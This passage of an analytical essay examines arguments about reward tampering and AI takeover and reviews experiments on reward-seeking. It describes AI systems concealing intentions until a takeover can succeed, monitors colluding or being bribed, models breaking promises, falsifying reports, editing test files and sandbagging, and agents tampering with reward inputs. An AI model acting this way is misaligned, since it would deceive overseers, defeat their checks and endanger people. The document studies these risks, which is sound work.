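| *Honest work* | 1.8 | 6 | 60 | 600 |

As an agent plans further ahead, the reward for honest work keeps growing, while the reward for open tampering levels off. A one-in-ten chance of being stopped therefore easily deters an agent that plans a hundred steps ahead, but not one that plans only ten.

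This suggests that people would catch the shorter-sighted agents first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar prediction about AI systems that care only about reward in the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). Such a system might not mind people finding out after it has rewarded itself, so its developers would probably notice that something was wrong. Cohen doubts that an agent unable to take over would cause a catastrophe, because it would avoid anything that could get it shut down.

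### Making sure that nobody intervenes

A long-horizon agent can still gain from tampering if it first removes people's ability to stop it. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and failure leaves it with nothing. If the attempt takes little time, it beats honest work at $r$ per step when $s > r$. The agent therefore needs a chance of success above 60 per cent when $r = 0.6$ and above 95 per cent when $r = 0.95$.

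The agent can also wait. With a horizon of 10,000 steps and an even chance of success, an immediate attempt is worth 5,000, less than the 6,000 from honest work. But if 1,000 steps of honest work would let the agent raise its chances to 90 per cent, waiting is worth $600 + 0.9 \times 9{,}000 = 8{,}700$. The agent looks well behaved while it waits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same strategy, in which an AI system hides its intentions until it has a workable plan. Such a system would also want to secure electricity and spare parts for its computer, which could mean controlling much of the economy.

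A plan to replace the agent soon would change this calculation. If the agent expects only ten more steps of honest work, with a total reward of 6, then an attempt that could bring a reward of 10,000 is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.06 per cent. People who want to deter an agent in this way therefore have to offer it enough future reward for honest work, which it would lose if the attempt failed.

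In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about agents that maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much they value an outcome. Most of them would have an incentive to seek near-absolute power, unless they already expect something very good without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. If many parties hold power and none can hope for anything close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks that knowing power is generally useful may not help us much in predicting what agents will do. Much of the disagreement about Cohen's conclusion is about whether the agent could gain near-absolute power.

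### How much protection is enough?

Cohen's interviewer proposes a more modest plan, in which the agent seals off its surroundings and keeps showing the camera pieces of paper. Cohen replies, "But what if a comet comes?" If the agent can raise its chance of receiving full reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, it will.

Even a small reduction in risk can gain the agent a lot of reward. If a failure would make the agent lose all million years of reward, cutting the risk from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ gains it 0.9 years of full reward on average. The next tenfold cut gains it about 33 days, and the one after that about three days.

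Once the camera registers a 1 at every step, using more energy doesn't lower the agent's reward. The agent would therefore keep adding protection for even a minute gain in safety, although the gains shrink and each one presumably takes more energy. It would stop at some point if protection reduced its reward. Cohen says that people have an intuitive sense that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. Designers could subtract energy use from the reward, but the deduction would have to reach the agent through the delivery process that it now controls.

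In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as threats to the camera. They argue that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and that if it can gain that much power and beats people in direct competition, it would leave them no energy to survive on. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reaches the same conclusion, "subject to two assumptions", and mentions growing food as one use of energy that people would lose.

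Earlier papers made weaker claims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward by hacking its reward function "won't be inclined to stop". Cohen and Hutter themselves wrote in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that stable wireheading "could plausibly require" control over all existing infrastructure.

The more cautious wording seems better supported. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would always have some use for more energy. But it would take all the energy only if every further project removed more risk than it created, and they don't show this. A bigger fortress means more machinery that can fail, and seizing the last farms might provoke an avoidable fight. When Ring and Orseau discuss how a goal-seeking agent might reach a safe state in which to use its delusion box, they mention hiding and negotiating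 as well as eliminating threats.

None of this is very reassuring, because an agent that stopped short of taking everything might still take far more than people could spare.

### Does wanting some power mean taking all of it?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the same question as an objection to a wider family of arguments. Showing that power would help many agents achieve their goals doesn't show that they would pursue it, and showing that they would pursue it doesn't show that they would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

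Cohen's agent has no such scruples, because it acts only for reward and, after the card test, no longer believes that people's welfare affects its reward. Thorstad's bank example is a good objection to applying the argument to a system with several goals, but it doesn't apply to this idealised agent.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents whose goals we don't know. Roughly, if we shuffle any set of rewards among the possible states, most shuffles favour moves that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues then conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

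Thorstad replies by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around and count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. If that prediction seems absurd, then counting an agent's options is a poor way to predict what it will do.

Cohen's argument avoids this objection because it starts from a particular belief about reward rather than a count of options. An agent that wants its camera to register a 1 has no interest in Dreamland unless the camera registers a 1 there. But the argument still has to get from some power to enough power to disempower everyone. That step depends on the fifth assumption and on the claim that more energy always helps, so Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument here is fair.

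Tarsney adds that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. By contrast, energy the agent uses to guard its camera can't be used to grow food.

### Why not just overwrite the memory cell?

One interviewer objects that an agent able to build a defence against comets could surely change a few lines of its own code. It could set the memory cell that holds its reward to 1 and leave the rest of the world alone.

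Cohen's reply depends on what the agent believes. If it believes that reward depends on what the camera sees, changing its code is pointless, because that doesn't change what the camera sees. If it believes that reward depends on the memory cell, overwriting the cell works, but only while the computer keeps running. An agent that only overwrites the cell should expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would also prevent anyone from changing the cell back.

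The interviewer isn't persuaded, because editing code is so much easier than taking over the world that the agent would presumably do it first. In the numerical example, though, the easier hack saves only the step spent putting up the card. If people still stop the agent with probability one half after each step, its expected total reward is at most 2. Cohen's reply therefore refutes the claim that overwriting the cell would be enough for a long-horizon agent.

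The memory-cell objection weakens the case for an immediate struggle over resources if nobody can tell that the agent has overwritten the cell. Such an agent could keep doing its ordinary work to avoid suspicion without losing any reward, and people would have little reason to interfere. It would still have reason to guard against people retiring it one day, but a single hidden cell needs much less protection than a camera in a public place.

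Cohen also says that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward forever would be wary of tinkering with its own computer, because something might go wrong. That is sensible, but the same caution would apply to any untried and risky scheme for defending the camera, which counts against the idea that the agent would never stop building.

The interviewers suggest that the agent could instead erase its memory of the times when it didn't receive full reward, or edit itself so that it believes the distal model again. Cohen answers that no hypothesis consistent with the agent's past rewards predicts that either change would bring more reward, so the agent has no reason to make either one.

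### Shorter horizons

Because the conclusion requires a long horizon, designers might try changing how the agent adds up its rewards. Using the average instead of the total wouldn't help, since over a long enough period the same behaviour maximises both. Discounting does reduce how much the agent gains by making its reward more secure. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, full reward forever is worth a million times one step's reward, so cutting the risk of losing it all from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ is worth less than one step's reward.

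Discounting is less of an obstacle if the agent can prepare quietly alongside its normal work. Suppose that it gives up $c$ per step for $k$ steps of preparation and then succeeds with probability $s$. The plan pays if

$$\gamma^k (s - r) > c\,(1 - \gamma^k).$$

When $r = 0.6$, $s = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, an agent that gives up all its honest reward while preparing gains from the plan only if the preparations take no more than about 400 steps. If it gives up just 0.05 per step, they can take up to about 1,900.

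How far a system trained in episodes would go for reward depends on how long it thinks its episode is. Redwood Research considers it unlikely that an AI system could irreversibly disempower people during an episode in which it builds a single training environment. Takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get reward if the system treats its whole deployment as one episode, or if it can cooperate with systems in other episodes.

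### Could other AI systems keep it in check?

People might use some AI systems to watch others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers making the reward function itself an agent that looks for situations the main system rates highly but a human would not. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks.

Cohen thinks using other agents as guards would fail. Guards no more capable than people would make no difference, and guards much more capable than people would intervene in the provision of their own rewards if they could. The most advanced agent could offer to create a helper that takes over the world and gives all of them maximal reward forever. Cohen sees no reason the guards would refuse, since they would only have to keep quiet.

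Cohen expects two equally capable agents to cooperate as well, because defending against a comet would protect both of their rewards. The interviewer suggests rewarding one agent for thwarting the other. Cohen calls the resulting stalemate unstable, since any lasting advantage for one side would end it. For example, if both agents had to work by persuading people, the one that lost people's trust would be almost powerless.

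These replies show that a guard can share the incentive to tamper, but not that it would accept the offer. Suppose a guard earns 0.6 per step for honest reports, the takeover has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the guard thinks the other agent would keep its promise with probability 0.7. Accepting is worth $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ per step, which is less than 0.6, so the guard should report the plot. In Cohen's version, the guards could perhaps inspect the helper's code, which would make the promise easier to trust, but he assumes that they would believe it.

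Redwood Research is more optimistic about monitors with short horizons. A monitor that cares only about reward in its own episode gains nothing by concealing another system's misconduct, and may lose reward if people find out. This protection could fail once attacks become too subtle for people to recognise, since the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting them. The attacker might also convince the monitor that staying silent will earn it reward after the attacker takes over.

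Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that systems of this kind are often satisfied by so little that other misaligned AI systems, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over. Honest developers could benefit from this too, if they can make a more believable offer. Whether guards would help therefore depends on their time horizons and on whose promises they trust, and Cohen's argument does not establish either one.

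### What does the ambiguity add?

One of the interviewers wonders whether the distinction between the distal and proximal models matters. Even an agent that was certain its reward came from the number on the box would lose reward if somebody switched it off, so it too would have reason to seek power. The argument therefore seems to rest mostly on the risk of interruption.

Cohen accepts that such an agent might seek power to make sure that everything goes well. But the box is assumed to measure how good the world is, so an agent that maximises the box's number does good things with that power. If the reward comes from a person reporting their own satisfaction, an agent that is sure of the distal model has to satisfy that person, who may not be satisfied with a world the agent has taken over.

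The first part of this answer is convincing. Suppose the agent's fortress uses so much energy that people starve, and the number on the box falls to 0.1 while the card in front of the camera reads 1. Agents with either model may want power, but one that believes the distal model expects a reward of 0.1 here, so it has a strong reason to keep people from starving. One that believes the proximal model expects a reward of 1 even if people starve.

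The example of the satisfied person is less convincing, because a powerful enough agent could drug or deceive that person, who might then be perfectly satisfied. Cohen says later in the interview that maximising someone's satisfaction would at least require a pretty good world, but he doesn't argue for this.

Without a magic box, an agent that is sure of the distal model could also be dangerous, because it would use its power to maximise a flawed measure. The ambiguity matters most when the designers have found a good measure, because even a perfect measure is useless if the agent learns to maximise only what the camera records.

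## Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

Cohen's argument is about agents that choose actions because they predict that those actions will bring reward. In much of today's reinforcement learning, a training program instead uses reward to adjust the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how the policy responds to each input, and the policy never receives the reward. This kind of training might produce a set of habits, or a goal such as reaching coins, without any interest in reward. Such a system would have no reason to put a card in front of Cohen's camera, even if it knew what the card would do.

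Alex Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open Thorstad criticises, made this objection in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". An interviewer on Hear This Idea raises the objection with Cohen and also mentions a follow-up post, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*.

### What reward does during training

Turner's essay deals mainly with policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of these, a policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$. The training program works out a reward $R$ and then changes the parameters:

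$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A high reward therefore makes the same action more likely in similar situations.

Suppose a robot either picks up a can or drives past it, and a single parameter sets the probability of picking it up to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the probability is 50 per cent. The robot picks up a can, the program computes a reward of 1, and with a learning rate of $\alpha = 1$ the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. After a second can it is 71 per cent. The robot now picks up more cans, but it never received the reward as an input, and a policy with one parameter is too simple to represent the concept of reward.

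*Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the same process from the policy's point of view, imagining that the policy is conscious. It wakes up with no memories, acts for a while and falls unconscious, then wakes again slightly more inclined towards some actions. The post compares reinforcement learning to telling 100 dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the rest, rather than to the common example of giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. The breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

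### From training to goals

Turner's argument needs several further premises, including that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, that computation probably involved recognising the rubbish, reaching for it and finding the bin. Reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they contribute to what it does, and Turner saw no particular reason for a robot to have them early in training.

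Another premise is that the robot will not try its reward button and discover that pressing it brings reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it tries every action often enough, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

According to this argument, the robot already has other goals by the time it is clever enough to understand the button. It can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and weaken its interest in rubbish. If it wants the rubbish in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button.

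This last step applies only while training continues, because pressing the button afterwards doesn't change the robot, which then has no reason to press it or avoid it. The essay also acknowledges that a robot that wants to keep its goals might take control of the button to stop people from using it. The robot would then be interfering with the delivery of its reward without caring about reward.

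The premise about exploration also has a gap. If the robot covers its camera by accident and the program receives a reward of 1, the update makes covering the camera more likely, because the formula has no term for whether the reward was correct. A policy could learn to tamper out of habit this way. Such a habit might explain a robot that often stands in front of its own camera, but is unlikely to explain one that prepares defences against comets.

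*Models Don't "Get Reward"* applies the argument to the familiar story that a chatbot rewarded for answers people approve of will fool them to get more reward. The post rejects the idea that the model seeks reward and offers two other explanations for deception. Training may strengthen deceptive answers simply because raters happened to approve of them. Or it may produce a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the raters' approval, which would give the model a reason to deceive.

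The post goes too far in concluding that a model won't learn to seek reward because it never sees the reward. People pursue plenty of things they have never seen, and a model that can read the tests for its code can predict its score without being shown the result. Redwood Research argues that people who find reward-seeking plausible should find some similar motives at least as plausible. The post's objection is therefore a reason to drop the assumption that training must produce a system that wants reward, but training may still sometimes produce one.

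### Trained on reward, or trying to get it

The phrase "reinforcement learning agent" can mean a system whose policy was produced by training with reward, or a reward maximiser, which chooses actions because it predicts that they will bring reward. AIXI is a reward maximiser by definition, but it was never trained. The CoinRun agent was trained with reward, but it later ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching.

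Turner's essay suggests distinguishing a reward maximiser from a system devoted to the task by offering a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. With Cohen's box, the choice might be between a card that reads 1 and a real improvement in the world that the camera fails to record. A reward maximiser reliably takes the card. If no similar choice comes up in training, the two systems can behave identically throughout.

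The objection is much weaker against some designs. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and then carries out the one with the highest predicted reward is close to Cohen's agent, even if a policy-gradient method trained some of its parts.

Cohen thinks the dispute is partly about wording. He considers saying that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning equivalent to saying that it just wants to win. In his terms, a system that cares only about the task violates his third assumption, because it gives the proximal model almost no weight. He prefers his own wording because it shows how large a bias such a system requires.

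The translation works for an agent that weighs both hypotheses by Bayes' rule, but it fits a policy-gradient method less well. The can-collecting robot never had a hypothesis about cameras that could retain its probability as evidence came in. The designers may not need any special effort to produce what looks like an enormous bias in Cohen's terms. It may be enough that cameras never played a part in the robot's decisions. Cohen would answer, with three arguments, that a sufficiently capable system can't stay this ignorant.

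### Learning the goal while acting

In his main reply, Cohen returns to the agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. During each game, the agent must see something that indicates what counts as success, such as the score, and treat it as evidence about what it should be doing. Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward". His argument depends on the agent taking certain observations as evidence about its goal and being able to interfere with them, which it can do because they reach it through physical equipment. An agent that plays Mario and watches the score at the bottom of the screen might tamper with its view of the score to find out whether the score itself is the goal.

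This is a good answer to the claim that a trained system never sees anything like reward. Many useful systems will need feedback while they work. For example, a personal assistant collects feedback when it asks what its user meant. But an agent can treat an observation as evidence about its goal without having the observation as the goal. A doctor who uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever needs an accurate reading, and cooling the thermometer wouldn't cure the patient. An agent that treats the score as a sign of how well it is playing has a similar reason to keep the display accurate.

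Cohen can reply that the agent can't learn from past experience whether the score is its goal or only a sign of its goal. In video games, whether it can learn this depends on the training. If the training program takes the reward from the game's memory, a policy that alters the display earns no extra reward, and training will favour policies that leave the display alone. An agent working in an office or a hospital may have no separate record of this kind to learn from. The reply therefore shows that a capable agent will often have an observation worth interfering with, but whether the agent wants to interfere still depends on the third assumption.

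### Very high reward without trying

Cohen calls his next argument the simplest. He doubts that a system could collect reward far better than any person "without trying", and thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show otherwise.

Earning high reward probably does require trying, but the system could be trying for something other than reward. A chess program can beat everyone by trying to win games, and if reward comes only from winning, pursuing reward as well would not improve its results. Pursuing reward earns more than pursuing the intended task only where the reward is faulty. Suppose a system trains on 100 kinds of task, and in five of them the grader, the program that scores the answers, gives full marks for a wrong answer and none for the right one. A system that always does the intended task earns 0.95 on average, while one that works out what each grader rewards earns 1. Training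 then favours following the grader, but only because of the five faulty tasks.

A system could also learn those five exceptions as separate habits. With thousands of graders, each wrong in its own way, a general skill of working out what each grader will reward becomes simpler than a separate habit for every exception. Cohen's argument is therefore much stronger for systems trained on a huge variety of imperfectly graded tasks than for a chess program.

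### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its relatives. It produced humans, yet few people aim at inclusive fitness, and many use contraception. Turner uses this example to argue that selecting for reward need not produce systems that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

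Cohen accepts that people don't maximise fitness, though he thinks we come pretty close. He attributes the shortfall to evolution being slow and rather dumb, and notes that it is still under way. He thinks that over many more generations, more people would probably aim at fitness explicitly, unless something irreversible happened first. He expects future learning algorithms to discard lower-reward policies much faster than evolution discards genes.

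He also notes that evolution can test a trait only in real organisms, so it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world can simulate a world with sperm banks, predict how various policies would do there, and correct them before the situation arises.

The argument from speed is only partly persuasive. Faster selection removes policies that lose reward, but a policy that pursues the task loses none as long as the task and the reward go together. Imagined cases are a better argument, because they can separate the task from the reward. Suppose the training program generates an imagined case in which the box shows 0.4 while a card in front of the camera reads 1. If the program's world model predicts a reward of 1, the imagined experience will teach the policy to cover the camera, even though no camera has ever been covered. If the model predicts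 0.4, it will not. The choice between the proximal and distal models remains, but it now depends on the training program's world model instead of the policy.

This applies only to training methods that use imagined experience. The loop in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* uses only episodes that the policy has actually played. The example of evolution refutes the claim that selection for something always produces a system that aims at it, but a single counterexample is weak evidence of how often it does. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to work on.

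### Evidence from language models

Language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, because they have learned from a vast amount of text, including text about exams, graders and AI training. They can therefore reason about what a grader will score highly early in reinforcement learning, and reward can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has accepted that this makes the pursuit of reward more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

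In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training progressed. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. This finding doesn't establish why the model acts as it does, since a model can discuss its grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader's preferences without mentioning them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

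They train two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Each copy trains on roughly 9,200 documents, which describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

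$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. When averaging across tasks, the study converts each rate to log-odds so that changes near 0 or 100 per cent remain visible.

The experiment includes an opposing party because a model's motive is unclear when it has a belief only about the grader. If it believes the grader likes comprehensions, it may write them because it infers that users must like them too. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted them. The researchers convey preferences through documents because models tend to recognise a prompt that states them directly as a test. One model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

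#### What the study found

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in every pairing that included the grader. The other pairings changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

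The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, about as often as it had before reading any documents. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40 and 24 per cent. Believing that the grader rewarded completed tasks rather than honesty therefore about doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and raised them nearly 70-fold late in training. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

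Redwood Research supplied two other models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the test files. The table compares their average gap for list comprehensions with that of the originals.

| Model and behaviour | Compared stages | Gap before, in percentage points | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, breaking a promise | Early and late checkpoint | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, list comprehensions | Original and trained to cheat | 33 | 86 |
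| Kimi K2.5, list comprehensions | Original and trained to cheat | 2 | 15 |

These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a system with no interest in what earns reward. A change in the late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about the grader was enough to make it mostly keep its promises, so breaking them was not just a habit.

The finding may not hold more widely, because it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also measured copies that they had altered by further training, and did not broadly check what else the documents had changed. The same team's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* reports one such side effect. They taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose its knowledge if it scored too well on a test, and the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened and did badly on purpose. Such side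 effects are a reason to distrust the exact size of any one gap, but they don't easily explain why the gap grew during training only when the grader was involved.

The lack of safety training also matters. A commenter on the forum version, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, expects safety training to make models give more weight to what OpenAI's leadership wants. That may be right, but the same commenter points out that gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training. That model tended to favour the grader even before anyone trained it to cheat.

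### Does it happen in everyday use?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but doubts that they do so everywhere. He regularly uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for programming, and reports that they do the work without trying to cheat. He argues that a system that treated every request as a test to beat would be far less useful than these models are. He thinks they can tell a graded exercise from a real user's request, and behave differently in each.

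He also separates reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. For example, Fable 5 has verbal habits that probably once pleased a grader. It can explain accurately why they don't work on a particular user, and then it uses them again. A system pursuing that user's approval would have stopped. This resembles Turner's picture of behaviour that was shaped by past reward but no longer serves any goal.

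A researcher on the Apollo and OpenAI study replied that nostalgebraist gives his own experience too much weight, and that other people regularly see models cheat in ordinary coding work. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They chose coding partly because they expected to find reward-seeking there.

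Measurements inside the models suggest the same thing. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which the commenter on the forum version quotes, reports internal signs of grader awareness that the model does not put into words, concentrated in coding environments where cheating is easy. This usually seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these internal representations, the model earned less reward in training, but its behaviour changed mainly in style and presentation. The representations were also less active in ordinary use than in training.

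### Pleasing a grader and tampering with it

By the changed-link test, a model that writes list comprehensions because it thinks the grader likes them is not tampering, since the grader still reads the code the model wrote and scores it as usual. The broken promise is not tampering either, because although it is dishonest towards the supervisor, the tests still work. Looking for the grading script and reading it, as some o3 checkpoints frequently did, is also not tampering unless the model then changes the script.

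*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's shorter account of the study, similarly distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may always skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without considering reward, and a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

A model might want to please its grader because it values approval for its own sake, as Cohen's agent values reward, or because it wants its developers to leave it unchanged so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both motives fit the study's results. The team thinks that current models probably value approval for its own sake, and proposes to test this by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A powerful system that values approval for its own sake would have reason to secure the source of approval for as long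 as possible, while one with another goal would lose interest in the grader as soon as the grader could no longer affect that goal.

The study therefore supports one premise of Cohen's argument, that training can produce systems whose actions depend on what they expect to earn reward. It did not test whether such a system would change the grader instead of satisfying it. But a model that breaks a promise to raise its score may also have a motive to change the grader, which Turner's rubbish-collecting robot lacks.

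## What experiments have found

Researchers have built several experiments in which a system can access its own reward or the information used to determine it. In some, the system tampers with the reward or that information, while in others it games the reward without tampering or fails to learn the task.

### Early test beds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments for testing how safely a learning agent behaves. In each one, the agent sees an ordinary reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what the designers want. These correspond to the implemented and the intended reward. Because the researchers wrote both, they could measure the difference between them exactly.

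In one gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes and receives a reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can tamper with its input by standing on one square, from which every tomato looks watered even as the plants dry out. In another gridworld, a tile in a corridor freezes the agent half the time. A longer route has a button that disables the tile, and the route with the button earns the most reward.

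Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score where the two differed. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling such problems.

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind introduced REALab, a simulated world where feedback reaches the agent through blocks that it can push. Agents trained by standard methods moved the blocks. Decoupled approval, a method in which people judge a different action from the one the agent takes, avoided this.

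### A reward the agent can fill by itself

A reward with a ceiling might seem safe from interference, because an agent can gain only so much from it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea with a reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does the matching thing. The overall drive is the sum of the squares,

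$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

and at each step the agent receives a satisfaction reward equal to the fall in $D$. If $D$ rises, the agent loses that amount.

The agent also has a task, DoorKey, in which it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is nearly 1 if the agent is quick and less if it is slow. In half of the runs, Metoyer turned one of the agent's seven actions, which was otherwise useless, into a reset that sets all three needs to zero. Using the reset is input tampering because it changes the numbers used to calculate the reward without the agent seeing, picking up or opening anything.

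In each run, the agent trained for two million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Metoyer used two growth rates for the needs, 1/160 and 1/40 per step, and ran agents with and without advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. A run counts as solved if the agent's average success rate near the end of training was at least 90 per cent.

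| Growth of needs, normalisation | Solved without reset, out of 20 | Solved with reset, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, on | 20 | 1 |
| Slow, off | 20 | 0 |
| Fast, on | 11 | 1 |
| Fast, off | 20 | 0 |
| *All 80 runs* | 71 | 2 |

In a second task, the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. It succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none with it.

#### Why the satisfaction reward cannot exceed 0.75

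Over an episode of $T$ steps, the satisfaction rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

Every value of the drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. $D_T$ is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the total is at most $D_0$, which is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$.

The reset doesn't avoid this. The first press can give the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow at 1/160 per step and the agent doesn't reduce them for 40 steps, each need reaches 0.25, $D$ reaches 0.1875, and the agent loses 0.1875 in reward. The next press gives back exactly that amount. However often the agent presses, each press after the first only returns the reward lost since the previous one.

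Metoyer also shows that the total still can't exceed $D_0$ when the discount rate $\gamma$ is below 1. Each intermediate value $D_t$ is added once with weight $\gamma^t$ and subtracted once with the larger weight $\gamma^{t-1}$. The two terms no longer cancel exactly, but what remains can only lower the total.

An agent that never reaches the goal receives only satisfaction reward, which is at most 0.75 per episode. If some route to the goal earns more than that, abandoning the task can't be the best policy. The proof doesn't show that such a route exists, because the needs grow while the agent walks and could push its satisfaction total below zero. Metoyer therefore took 200 layouts of the grid, found the shortest solution to each, and added up the rewards along the way. At the two growth rates in the table, the shortest solution earned at least 1.187 in every layout, even without a press.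 Adding one press at the start, and sometimes another just before the goal, raised the minimum to 1.462.

A policy that follows the incentive presses reset once or twice and then completes the task. The agents with the reset earned only about 0.7, less than half of the available reward.

Metoyer made this check after the experiments. It assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, but the real agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. This difference probably matters little, because the agents without the reset had the same limited view and mostly solved the task, and their policies would still have earned well over 0.75 in the version with the reset.

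#### What went wrong in learning

With seven actions, an agent that acts at random presses reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode. Its needs therefore stay low, and it should collect most of the 0.75 without any skill. Metoyer suggests that these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when normalisation rescales each batch. He didn't test this explanation, but the training records fit it. All but one of the 80 runs with the reset reached the goal by chance, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had begun to learn the task and then lost that progress.

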